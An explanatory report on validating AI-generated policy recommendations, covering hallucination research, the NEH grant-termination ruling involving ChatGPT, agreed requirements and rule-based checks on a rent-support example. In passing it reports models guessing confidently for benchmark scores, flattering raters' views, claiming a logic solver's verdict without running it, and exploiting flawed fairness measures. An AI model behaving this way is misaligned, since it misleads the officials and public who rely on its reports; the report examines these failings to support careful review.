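# Validating AI-Generated Policy Recommendations

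## What it means to validate a policy recommendation

A policy recommendation proposes that a government do something, such as change a benefit, fund a programme or write a rule, and gives reasons for it. Officials and advisers increasingly prepare these proposals with large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The US Transportation Department, for example, has planned to draft regulations this way. A recommendation is AI-generated if its substance comes wholly or partly from an AI system. This includes any proposal for which a model picked the options, estimated the costs or supplied the argument, however much an official later rewrote it, but not one that an official worked out and a model only corrected for grammar. Validating a recommendation means finding out, before anyone acts on it, whether it meets the requirements set for it and serves the people it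 is meant to serve.

Validating a policy recommendation differs from checking an automated decision about one person. A system that refuses a housing claim applies an existing rule to one claimant's facts, and a reviewer can compare the rule with the facts. A policy recommendation proposes the rule itself. It may affect thousands of people, and most of its effects have not yet happened when reviewers check it. Reviewers do have more time, because a human authority has to adopt the proposal before it takes effect.

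*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) treats policymaking as information processing and divides it into four functions: collection, interpretation, synthesis and drafting. In collection, a language model can search more citizen submissions, parliamentary debates and existing policies than a team could read. In interpretation, it compares and analyses that material in a form that people can review. In synthesis, it draws patterns from many documents into a first overview for experts to question. Drafting includes restructuring unclear text and rewording it for different audiences, and Fourie and colleagues think models are perhaps most capable here. But if the search missed every submission from one region, the summary will leave that region out, and the draft will read just as smoothly.

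### Why fluent text can be wrong

A language model writes an answer one token (a common word fragment or symbol) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token based on patterns in its training text, and the software picks one. The output is therefore a plausible continuation of the prompt, and Fourie and colleagues advise policymakers to treat it as unverified until someone has compared it with original sources.

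Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain mathematically why such text contains confident falsehoods, or "hallucinations". They start from a task that looks easier than writing: sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones, where half the test statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do this sorting if one accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that

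error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is wrong. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ is the gap between the probability that the model gives to the accepted statements as a group and their true probability. Both subtracted terms are often small. For a person's birthday, one date is true and 364 are false, and δ should be small after the initial training on large bodies of text. So a model that cannot tell true from false on some subject will also write falsehoods about it, even if its training text contained no errors.

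Language models make the most errors on facts that follow no pattern and rarely appear in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong because the text repeats them so often. Policy papers are full of facts that, like birthdays, follow no pattern and are seldom repeated, such as the number of households on one council's waiting list or the date a minor regulation took effect.

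Later training removes many of these errors, but most benchmarks work against it by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 points.

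Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that raters prefer answers that agree with them. In a policy office, this training would favour whatever conclusion the question already suggested.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain, though it accepts that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. This disagreement matters less to someone who already has a finished recommendation, because the model did not abstain on any of the claims in it.

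The same prompt can also produce a different answer the next time. Software usually draws each token partly at random, but answers can vary even with that randomness switched off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A busy server processes more requests together, which can change the order of the additions. The tiny difference that results may change which token is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

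How much a model's answers vary when a prompt is repeated depends on the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Advice can vary much less. In *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), repeating a prompt changed the share of stocks that models recommended to a household by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, while changing one answer about attitude to risk changed it by 10.5 to 16.3 points on average. An official who reruns a prompt and gets much the same advice has therefore learned little about whether the inputs were right.

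### Verification and validation

The second edition of *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guide to checking UK government analysis, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification establishes that an analysis is free of errors and satisfies its specification. Validation establishes that the analysis is appropriate for its purpose, and so meets the needs of its intended users. Software engineers have an older formula for the same distinction, which *the difference between verification and validation* (2010) repeats from a question list written for NASA. It describes validation as "building the right system" and verification as "building the system right".

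Suppose a county asks an AI system for a plan to cut its rural bus subsidy by 10%, with no route losing more than a quarter of its services. The system's plan saves 10.4%, cuts no route by more than 22%, and contains no arithmetic mistakes, so it passes verification. But it saves the money by dropping the first morning bus on nine routes, and those buses carry patients to the hospital's dialysis clinic. The county wanted a cheaper service that people could still use, so the plan fails validation. Another plan might keep the morning buses and leave passengers better off, but it would fail verification if it saved only 7%.

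The line between verification and validation can move. Once the county writes down that every route must reach the hospital by nine o'clock, anyone with a timetable can verify whether the routes do so. Validation then covers the requirements that nobody thought to write down or that could not be written down. That is why Glover (2014), in *Verification and Validation for the AQuA Book*, the background paper to the guide's first edition, treats validation as a shared judgement among the people competent to make it.

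Official documents do not use "verification" and "validation" consistently. In one passage, the Government Analysis Function itself describes confirming that the analysis meets its specification as an example of validation. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2019), the international standard for professional validation and verification bodies, usually called 17029, distinguishes the two by time. Verification confirms that claims about past events are truthful, while validation examines the assumptions, limitations and methods behind claims about the future to confirm that those claims are plausible. ISO/IEC reviewed the standard in 2025 and left it unchanged.

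Under ISO/IEC 17029, the bus plan's statement about last year's passenger numbers calls for verification, while its forecast of next year's fare income calls for validation. Under the AQuA Book's definitions, a checker could both verify that the analyst used the agreed method for the forecast and validate that a forecast of fare income is what the county needed. The AQuA Book's definitions are more practical here because a recommendation usually mixes past facts with predictions in the same paragraph. The standard is still a useful reminder that when a recommendation predicts an effect, a checker can confirm in advance only that the prediction is plausible.

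### The system, the recommendation and the process

People who say they have "validated the AI" may mean, among other things, that they tested the AI system (the model and the software around it) across many tasks. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft specification that went back to its committee in October 2025, covers this kind of work: mathematical proofs that a system has some property, simulation, and evaluation methods such as benchmarks. The draft warns that AI systems can give varying outputs and can change after deployment, through software updates or new data. It also states that its audience and scope differ from those of ISO/IEC 17029, despite the nearly identical vocabulary.

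Checking a single recommendation is closer to what ISO/IEC 17029 covers. The standard deals with claims, which can take the form of a report or a project plan. A claim should be clearly identifiable and capable of consistent evaluation against specified requirements. A draft recommendation to "improve rural access" does not meet these criteria, because it gives a checker nothing to measure.

The process that produced the recommendation needs its own check, covering the question the official put to the model, the documents given to the model, the number of runs, and the reason for keeping one output over another. If an official runs a prompt six times and keeps the version the minister will like, no benchmark would catch the fault, and a fact-check of that version might not either. The Government Analysis Function counts most AI models as black boxes, whose inner workings nobody can readily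 inspect, so it puts more weight on the design of the analysis and on experts' scrutiny of the outputs. It requires independent assurance of all analysis. It also asks that analysis be repeatable, with an allowance that suits language models: where a method involves randomness, a second run need not match the first exactly, as long as the results are as expected.

Some evidence suggests that process deserves the attention. Glover reports an exercise in which experienced civil service analysts attributed about 80% of errors in analysis to the process and 20% to the content. These percentages are practitioners' impressions from 2014, before anyone drafted policy with language models. Because language models can invent figures, content may well account for a larger share of errors now.

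### Why a good score does not clear a recommendation

A strong test result for the system cannot replace the other checks, though vendors and departments may be tempted to rely on it because they usually have the most evidence about the system. Suppose a model gets 98% of factual claims right and a recommendation rests on 20 such claims. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 claims are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About one in three such recommendations would therefore contain at least one false claim, and the test score cannot be used to identify which recommendations those are.

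An average can also stay the same while individual results change. For *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), researchers had a language model recommend a party to each of 6,022 survey respondents, then repeated the process. The overall split between parties was almost identical, which the researchers reasonably found reassuring in a study of party bias. Yet only 85% of respondents got the same party both times, so some 900 people received different advice on the second run. A minister who receives one recommendation is in the same position as a single respondent, because a stable average does not show that a second run would produce the same advice.

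A high quality score also does not guarantee that an answer is right. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), researchers asked Claude 4.7 whether HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, makes a site safe. Two of the answers scored 9 or above for quality. According to one, HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check on the site's domain, while according to the other, it guarantees only encryption. They cannot both be right, and the scores do not show which, if either, is correct.

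System tests are still worth running. A department can use them to choose between models, rule out a weak one, and decide how closely to check the chosen model's output. A poor score is a good reason for more checking, but even after a good score, the department needs to examine the recommendation itself.

### The order of the work

That examination starts before the model writes anything, when someone with the authority to do so sets the requirements. Once the model has produced a recommendation, the requirements that can be written as rules are checked first, because a computer can test a budget ceiling in seconds and a plan that exceeds it needs no further checking. The next step is to check whether the sources exist, since models sometimes fabricate them, and whether they support the recommendation's claims. Some requirements, such as clear reasoning, cannot be checked in either way and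 need scores from experts, perhaps with a second language model as a judge.

The likely effects take longest to test because they haven't happened yet and have to be estimated with forecasts and trials. Then an official inside government approves the work and takes responsibility for it, and people outside government with no stake in the result verify it again. Following this order saves effort, but a later step can still send the work back to an earlier one. A county that discovers the missing dialysis bus while testing effects has to return to the beginning and write a new requirement.

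## What counts as an agreed requirement

A conformity check tests one recommendation against one requirement and ends in pass, fail or cannot tell. A pass means little if whoever set the requirement lacked the authority to do so, or if someone adjusted it after reading the model's output. Before checking anything, a team therefore needs to know which of its requirements are agreed parameters. An agreed parameter is a requirement, limit or weight that someone with the authority to set it has adopted through a process others can trace.

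### Where requirements come from

Constitutions and statutes determine what a government may do. Ministers add objectives, such as fewer evictions, legislatures and finance ministries set budgets, and the public responds to consultations. The commissioner, the person or body asking for the analysis, has to turn all this into a specification. The Government Analysis Function expects a specification to cover the question, its context, the boundaries of the work, the deadline, the resources and the level of assurance the commissioner wants. A committee can act as commissioner, but one person, such as its chair, must be accountable for the role.

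When these sources conflict, law prevails over policy. In the United States, the Constitution overrides statutes, and statutes override regulations and presidential orders. The UK has no single written constitution, but an Act of Parliament overrides a minister's objective. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, held that a minister must use discretion granted by an Act to further that Act's purposes. The commissioner's specification ranks lowest, although it usually contains most of the numbers a checker will use.

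Two US judges applied this order on the same day in September 2026, according to Education Week's *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (2026). One held that the Education Department could not penalise applications for teacher-training grants based on criteria that Congress had told it to promote. In the other case, the White House budget office had attached footnotes to the documents that release money for education research. The footnotes required the research institute to follow a presidential order against "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The budget office relied on one sentence in a spending law that mentions footnotes, but the judge did not accept that so slight a reference gave it this power. On that reasoning, officials can't use budget paperwork to add a policy condition that no statute supports.

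A shortage of money does not usually cancel a legal duty. In *Tandy* (1998), the House of Lords ruled that East Sussex council could not cut a sick pupil's home tuition from five hours a week to three to save money. The council had a duty to arrange "suitable" education, and what suited the girl did not depend on the council's finances.

Consultation responses rarely bind anyone, but a decision can be unlawful because of how officials consulted. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against Haringey council, which had consulted residents on a cut to council tax support without telling them about alternatives such as raising council tax or drawing on reserves. Officials have to consult while a proposal can still change, give people enough information and time to respond, and consider the responses properly.

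Two requirements of equal rank sometimes conflict, as when a minister wants both faster payments and fewer fraudulent claims. A language model will usually produce some compromise between them even if nobody asks for one. An analyst can point out the conflict, but the minister has to settle it.

### The Learned Societies case

In April 2025, US officials used ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to end, and ended more than 1,400, worth over $100 million. On 7 May 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the terminations were unlawful (McMahon, 2026).

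Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to support scholarship, museums, archives and public education. By law, NEH's chair decides on each grant, normally after a recommendation from a council that includes 26 private citizens. Congress's list of uses for the money includes work that reflects the diversity of American heritage, including minority, rural and tribal cultures. The chair must also give particular regard to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented.

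In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh took over the review. They were employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's executive office, and neither had experience administering grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and had sorted grants into lists, including one called "Craziest Grants".

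Fox then looked for more grants to end among those that NEH staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and give a reason, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

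ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted its new pavilion to be "inclusive", for repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and for an edition of ancient Roman laws. It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas.

Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into the spreadsheets he used to draw up the final list. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, did not know that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason showed no link to DEI, but conceded that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and Fox sent the termination letters under McDonald's name. Of the 1,400 or more grants terminated, officials ended 1,057 because they had marked them as DEI and the rest because NEH had awarded them under President Biden. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on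 Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) overstates ChatGPT's part by treating its output as the basis for all the terminations.

McMahon found the terminations unlawful on three grounds. Ending grants because of the views they seemed to express, or because a political opponent's administration had awarded them, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Choosing which grants to end by race, religion, sex and similar characteristics violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. And DOGE had no power over NEH grants, because Congress had not given it any and a presidential order could not.

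The government's lawyers attributed any bias in the classifications to ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She held that an AI system's classifications become the government's own once officials adopt them as part of an official act.

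The ruling does not depend on the absurdity of ChatGPT's answers. McMahon considered it irrelevant whether a DEI label was correct, because the label was enough to end the grant. Even if ChatGPT had applied a careful definition of DEI without a mistake, the terminations would have been unlawful, because nobody had the right to set the parameter it was applying.

Ascher concludes that language models are tools rather than sources of authority, and that agencies should use them only where accountable officials can review and validate the work. This advice is sound but would not have been enough here. A diligent reviewer who compared every answer with the grant description would have saved the whaling museum's funding but still let the discussions of minority history lose theirs, even though Congress had told NEH to support that kind of work.

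The part of the ruling about authority would carry over to a housing benefit, but the free-speech part would not, because it applies to NEH as a funder of other people's speech. McMahon also accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. Her ruling may not be final, since the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit is considering the case, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group.

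### Tests for an agreed parameter

Before relying on a requirement, a checker should ask who had the power to set it, where it is recorded, whether it predates the output, and how people can change it.

The checker should be able to trace the requirement to a law that gives the person who set it the authority to do so. A senior title or a signature is not enough, as McDonald's name on the termination letters shows. Delegated authority counts only within its limits. For example, NEH's council may let the chair decide alone on applications for $30,000 or less, but the council must review those decisions afterwards.

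People can also give the model authority without intending to. Because Fox didn't define DEI, ChatGPT in effect supplied the definition, which could vary from one grant to the next. The same thing happens when an official asks a model for a "fair" or "proportionate" reform without defining the term.

An agreed requirement should be recorded. The Government Analysis Function recommends a decisions log that describes each decision and gives its date, the reason for it, who made it and who signed it off. It recommends a similar log for assumptions, with estimates of each assumption's reliability and effect on the result. If an AI system does the work, the log should also include the exact prompt, since the prompt may contain the only working version of the requirement. In the NEH litigation, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which explained how officials had selected the grants.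 The criteria and the use of ChatGPT came out only after the judge ordered a fuller search, which yielded about 3,700 more documents.

An agreed requirement is dated before the output it is used to judge, and it specifies the measure, because almost any plan will satisfy some version of a vague requirement. Suppose a ministry could measure fairness to rural tenants in five ways, and an unfair plan has a 20% chance of passing each one by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. An official who picks the measure after seeing the results could therefore defend about two in three unfair plans. Real measures overlap, which lowers the figure, but a language model can suggest many more than five, which raises it.

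Requirements sometimes need to change, as they did when the county discovered its missing dialysis bus. Whoever had the authority to set the requirement should adopt the new version and give a reason, and the old version should stay in the log. The team then has to recheck every plan, including those that failed under the old wording. At NEH, by contrast, the criterion drifted. A senior official there testified that DOGE began with grants related to DEI and later included any that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

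Changes that affect past decisions need particular care, because people have relied on those decisions. For example, some NEH grant holders had taken a year's leave from their jobs as a condition of the award. Ferrarin reported in *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 a US appeals court refused to suspend a judgment that in effect stops officials from ending existing grants solely because of the president's current priorities. The court found that the government had not shown that waiting for its appeal would cause irreparable harm. This finding leaves open whether the judgment was right.

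A requirement has to pass all four tests. The order against DEI grants was written down in January 2025, two months before Fox and Cavanaugh arrived at NEH, but the early date could not make up for the missing authority. A requirement can pass all four tests and still be unwise, in which case the remedy is to persuade whoever set it to change it.

### The rent-support example

Suppose a housing ministry runs a scheme that helps low-income tenants pay their rent. About 40,000 households are eligible, 32,000 of them urban and 8,000 rural. The ministry asks an AI system to recommend a reform of the scheme and sets five requirements.

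| | Requirement | Source | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Yearly cost is at most £50 million, with 95% probability | Budget | Hard limit |
| R2 | No household in the poorest fifth loses support | Minister | Hard limit |
| R3 | The reform is within existing legal powers | Statute | Hard limit |
| R4 | Every factual claim rests on a real source that supports it | Commissioner | Hard limit |
| R5 | The reform is "fair to rural tenants" | Minister | Undecided |

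R2 and R5 are public-interest parameters, meaning they represent the good of the people affected, although R5 is too vague to check as written. R1 already includes a judgement about risk, since it allows a 1 in 20 chance of overspending. If the law entitled every eligible tenant to a fixed payment and the total came to £53 million, R3 would override R1, and the ministry would have to find the money or ask the legislature to change the law.

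A hard limit rules out any plan that breaks it, however good the plan is otherwise. A goal can give way to another goal, at a rate that somebody has to set. Written as a formula, the task is to find the plan *x* that meets every hard limit and has the highest value of

w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + …

where each *v* measures how far the plan achieves one goal and each *w* is the weight of that goal.

Turning a hard limit into a goal can reverse the result. Suppose the ministry scores plans out of 100, with 50 points for protecting the poorest fifth of households and 50 for saving money. One plan protects all of these households and achieves 20% of the hoped-for savings, so it scores 50 + 10 = 60. Another protects 90% of them and achieves 60% of the savings, so it scores 45 + 30 = 75 and wins, although one in ten of the poorest households loses support. R2 would have excluded the second plan before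 scoring.

Under R2, a reform that would leave thousands of households better off fails if a single poor household loses its support. Ministers should therefore keep hard limits for things they would refuse to trade for any benefit. The wording of the specification can distinguish these limits from other requirements. The Government Analysis Function's guidance uses "shall" for requirements that apply in all circumstances and "should" for recommendations that people must either follow or explain why they have not.

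Some matters fit neither category, and the specification should reserve them for a named person's judgement. In *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics*, Turobov (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a member of a political committee and assess the UK's compensation scheme for people infected by contaminated blood. The model advised against adopting the regulations and recommended revising them to add timelines, an impact assessment and a budget allocation. Turobov objects that it treated a moral and political question as a procedural one. One answer from a model long since surpassed is weak evidence about today's AI systems. But the question of how much a state owes people it has harmed is a good example of one to reserve, because no checker could mark the answer pass or fail. The specification should also state when the named person will decide and what they must read first,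 or the matter may go unexamined.

### Accounts of the public interest

Whether R2 should be a hard limit depends on how one defines the public interest. Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), defined the interest of a community as the sum of its members' interests. On this account, a policy is good if it adds more to their total happiness than it takes away. The natural parameters are then total benefit and total loss, and a loss to one household is acceptable if others gain more.

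This does not make the account indifferent to poverty, since an extra pound usually matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. The 2022 edition of the *Green Book*, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, allows analysts to weight gains and losses accordingly:

weight = (median income ÷ household's income)^1.3

A pound counts as £1 for a household on the median income and as about £2.46 for one on half the median. Suppose a reform takes £5 million a year from tenants on half the median income and, using savings on administration, gives £10 million to tenants on the median. Without weights, the reform produces a net gain of £5 million. With them, the loss to the poorer tenants counts as £12.3 million, so the reform produces a net loss of £2.3 million. The exponent of 1.3 determines the result, so it needs to be agreed just as much as the budget does.

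John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), denied that gains to some people can justify overriding the basic rights of others. He asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone, then allow economic inequalities only where these most benefit the worst off and everyone has a fair chance at the better positions. Such an account produces hard limits and parameters about the poorest group. The economist John Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who did not know their place in society would maximise average welfare instead, because giving absolute priority to the worst outcome means ignoring how unlikely it may be.

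R2 resembles Rawls's view but is stricter in one respect. Rawls was concerned with the prospects of the worst-off group under a society's main institutions, so his principle could allow a reform in which a few poor households lose but the group as a whole gains. R2 would not allow this, because it protects each household's present support. A minister might still want that protection, perhaps because people have signed leases counting on the support, but quoting Rawls would not be enough to justify it.

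On a third account, the public interest is whatever emerges from a fair procedure, not something defined by a measure of outcomes. Jürgen Habermas argued in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discussion. For rent support, this means that tenants must see the plan and its alternatives while both can still change, and the ministry must answer their objections. A model's prediction of what tenants would say does not meet these requirements, because no tenant has had a hearing. The main weakness of a purely procedural account is that a minority can lose every time. Rural tenants, who make up only a fifth of those eligible, could be outvoted on every reform even if each vote were fair. Habermas therefore makes basic rights a condition of a legitimate procedure.

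Whoever has the lawful authority to set the parameters decides which account is right, and most real specifications mix all three. The checker doesn't have to make that choice, but does need to notice when a measure from one account replaces a requirement from another. For example, if an analyst tests R2 by showing that the poorest fifth gains on average, the plan may pass even though hundreds of poor households lose their support.

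### Turning fairness into a number

When a requirement is stated as a number, different checkers can reach the same result, the public can see what the ministry has promised, and an official cannot easily reinterpret the requirement once a plan fails it. Without a stated measure, decisions can become impossible to explain. In his deposition, McDonald could not say why some grants had survived when similar ones had not.

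The usual objection is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target (Goodhart's law). AI makes this problem worse because a model can generate hundreds of plans and keep the ones that pass, including any that pass only because the measure is flawed. Choosing a number can also be a moral choice that looks technical, as with the exponent of 1.3. Some of what people mean by fairness, such as whether officials treat them with respect, may have no good measure.

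For R5, the ministry decides to measure fairness by take-up, the share of eligible households that actually receive support. Urban take-up is now 78% and rural take-up is 70%. The minister decides that after the reform, rural take-up must be within five percentage points of urban take-up. Anyone with the figures can now check R5, and the current scheme would fail it by three points.

But a plan can meet the limit without helping any rural tenants. If a new online form lowers urban take-up to 75%, the gap shrinks to five points and the plan passes, even though 960 fewer urban households receive support. A plan can also pass by changing who counts as eligible. At present, 5,600 of the 8,000 eligible rural households receive support. If the reform ends eligibility for 500 rural households that have never claimed, take-up rises to 5,600 out of 7,500, or 74.7%, and the gap falls to 3.3 points.

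The rural average can also hide large differences. Suppose take-up reaches 78% among 6,000 rural households near towns but only 62% among 2,000 in remote areas. The rural average is 74%, four points below the urban rate, so the plan passes even though remote tenants are 16 points behind urban ones. Take-up also doesn't measure how much each household receives, how long it waits, or how far it must travel to prove its identity.

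The ministry can close some of these gaps by adding three requirements to R5: neither rate may fall below its present level, eligible households must be counted under the present rules, and remote areas must be reported separately. It could also add limits on payments, waiting times and travel, but each new limit would exclude some good plans and give a model another target to exploit. It is more sensible to stop at the first three and let the minister decide, after hearing from rural tenants, whether the remaining differences are fair. The log should also note that take-up is a proxy for fair access, so that a later checker can recognise a plan that meets the take-up requirement without making access fair.

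Until the reform starts, a checker can test only a forecast of take-up. After that, the ministry will still have to estimate take-up from surveys, because it has no list of eligible households that never applied. If it surveys 1,000 eligible households in each area and finds take-up of 74% and 78%, the 95% margin of error on the four-point gap is about plus or minus 3.7 points. The true gap could be anywhere from close to zero to almost eight points, so the correct result for R5 is "cannot tell". The ministry could survey more households or require a smaller measured gap, but it should choose between these options before it sees the figures.

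## Checking requirements that can be written as rules

The ministry needs survey results before it can settle R5, but it can check R2 on the day the draft arrives. Whether a reform would leave a poor household with less support depends on the present award formula, the proposed one, and the definition of a poor household. Two people who agree on these must reach the same answer, so a computer can check the requirement. The same is true of most budget ceilings, eligibility conditions, deadlines and lists of required documents.

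### From a sentence to a pass condition

Under R2, no household in the poorest fifth may lose support. A household could lose support because its award shrinks, because a new condition makes it ineligible, or because payments stop while the ministry changes systems. Because a recommendation can avoid one of these and still cause another, the team splits R2 into three requirements before it sees the model's output, and gives each an identifier and a pass condition. A later reader can use the identifier R2.1 to trace the requirement back to R2 and, through the decisions log, to the minister who set it.

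When the recommendation arrives, the team links each requirement to the passage that should meet it. Engineers call this record of links requirements traceability.

| | Pass condition, for households in the poorest fifth | Passage in the recommendation | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2.1 | The new award is at least the present one at every income | Award formula | Logic solver | Fail |
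| R2.2 | Every household eligible now stays eligible | Eligibility conditions | Comparison of old and new conditions | Pass |
| R2.3 | No household misses a payment during the changeover | None | Reading | Cannot tell |

Each requirement should link to a passage, and each passage to a requirement. If a requirement has no passage, as with R2.3, the model left something out. An official should decide whether to keep any passage that has no requirement, such as an extra identity check nobody asked for. R2 fails if any part fails and passes only if every part passes. R2.3 is "cannot tell" because a plan with no passage on the changeover might or might not interrupt payments. The team should ask for the missing passage and then check it like any other.

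The team then translates each pass condition into logic or code, runs it, and records the result with the date, the version of the recommendation, the code, and the program's own output. That output matters if a language model did the checking. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of models that translate legal text into logic, found cases in which a model reported a solver's verdict without running the solver. The model reported that the text implied a conclusion or contradicted it, but when the code was run, the solver found neither. The correct result was therefore "cannot tell", not the pass or fail that the model had reported.

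A safer arrangement uses the language model only to read the document. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) splits an organisation's policy into formal rules and small factual questions. A language model answers the questions from passages in the document, and an ordinary program applies the rules to the answers. For R2.1, the model would only have to find the proposed formula and the passage that contains it. A reviewer can check that answer in a minute, and the program would then compare the proposed formula with the present one. Malik and colleagues tested the method on companies' non-disclosure agreements, which are shorter and more uniform than policy papers.

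### Checking for missing parts

The easiest check is whether the recommendation contains the parts the law requires. In the United States, for example, the public notice of a proposed regulation must normally cite the legal authority for the rule and either set out the rule's terms or describe the issues involved. A program can look for each part by its heading, and a language model can find parts that appear under unexpected headings.

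A required part that seems to be missing from a document may be in an attachment. *Leveraging Generative AI for Validating the Quality of DoD Acquisition Packages* (Nangia and Wardwell, 2025) describes a US Navy project that uses a language model to find clauses missing from defence contracts. The model reads a structured data file that lists the clauses written into each contract. But contracts also adopt clauses by reference, in attachments that the file does not contain. Nangia and Wardwell therefore treat an absent clause as a possible omission that an expert must confirm against the full contract. A policy team should do the same when a model has read the main paper but not its annexes.

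Completeness checks also reveal nothing about quality. A paragraph headed "Legal authority" that cites a repealed Act would pass.

### Law written as code

Checking is easier if the current rules are already written as a program. OpenFisca, free software that began in France in 2011, stores each tax or benefit as a formula, with the dates when each rate applies. An analyst enters a household's circumstances and a date, and OpenFisca calculates what the household owes or receives. A ministry could add the proposed formula and compare its results with those of the current one for thousands of households.

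Statutes tend to state a general rule and then list exceptions, sometimes many pages later. Catala, a programming language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced in 2021, lets programmers write rules in the same form. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which builds on Catala, interprets a single value from a program as a definite legal answer, a conflict as an ambiguity in the law, and an empty result as a gap. Suppose the rent reform had a lower withdrawal rate for rural tenants and another for disabled tenants, but no rule for people who are both. The program would report a conflict for a disabled rural tenant, while a language model writing prose might well pick one of the rates without mentioning the other.

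Code that experts write by hand can also be wrong. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) recounts that a Catala version of French family benefits matched the official simulator and exposed a rule that OpenFisca had omitted. Reviewers can check code more easily if they can match each line to the paragraph of law it came from. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) uses language models to translate legal provisions into Python code that keeps the law's hierarchy, conditions and cross-references, which should make errors easier to trace.

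The program also has to apply the rules that were in force on the relevant date. Bae studied which Korean companies counted as small or medium-sized enterprises, a status that brings tax and other benefits. Korea changed the definition in 2015, but a provision at the end of the amending decree let companies that qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 2018. A program without that provision agreed with the companies' own disclosures in 83 to 86% of cases for 2015 to 2017, and adding it raised agreement to 89 or 90%. A checker who encodes only the main text of a reform can miss transition rules like this one, and many of the people who lose from a reform do so during the transition.

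### Finding a household that loses

The rent-support scheme now pays a monthly award, in pounds, of

400 − 0.20(y − 1000)

where *y* is the household's monthly income. A household on £1,000 receives £400, and each further pound of income reduces the award by 20p. This rate of withdrawal is called the taper. The AI system recommends a higher starting award and a steeper taper:

432 − 0.30(y − 1000)

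Both formulas apply from £1,000 until the award reaches zero. For simplicity, assume no household in the scheme has less than £1,000. The poorest fifth have up to £1,400.

Spot checks can miss failures of R2.1, as the last two rows below show. An analyst might test only incomes of £1,000, £1,100, £1,200 and £1,300. Households gain at all four, so the reform would appear to pass.

| Monthly income | Present award | Proposed award (taper 0.30) | Change | Award with taper 0.28 |
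|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £400 | £432 | +£32 | £432 |
| £1,100 | £380 | £402 | +£22 | £404 |
| £1,200 | £360 | £372 | +£12 | £376 |
| £1,300 | £340 | £342 | +£2 | £348 |
| £1,320 | £336 | £336 | £0 | £342.40 |
| £1,400 | £320 | £312 | −£8 | £320 |

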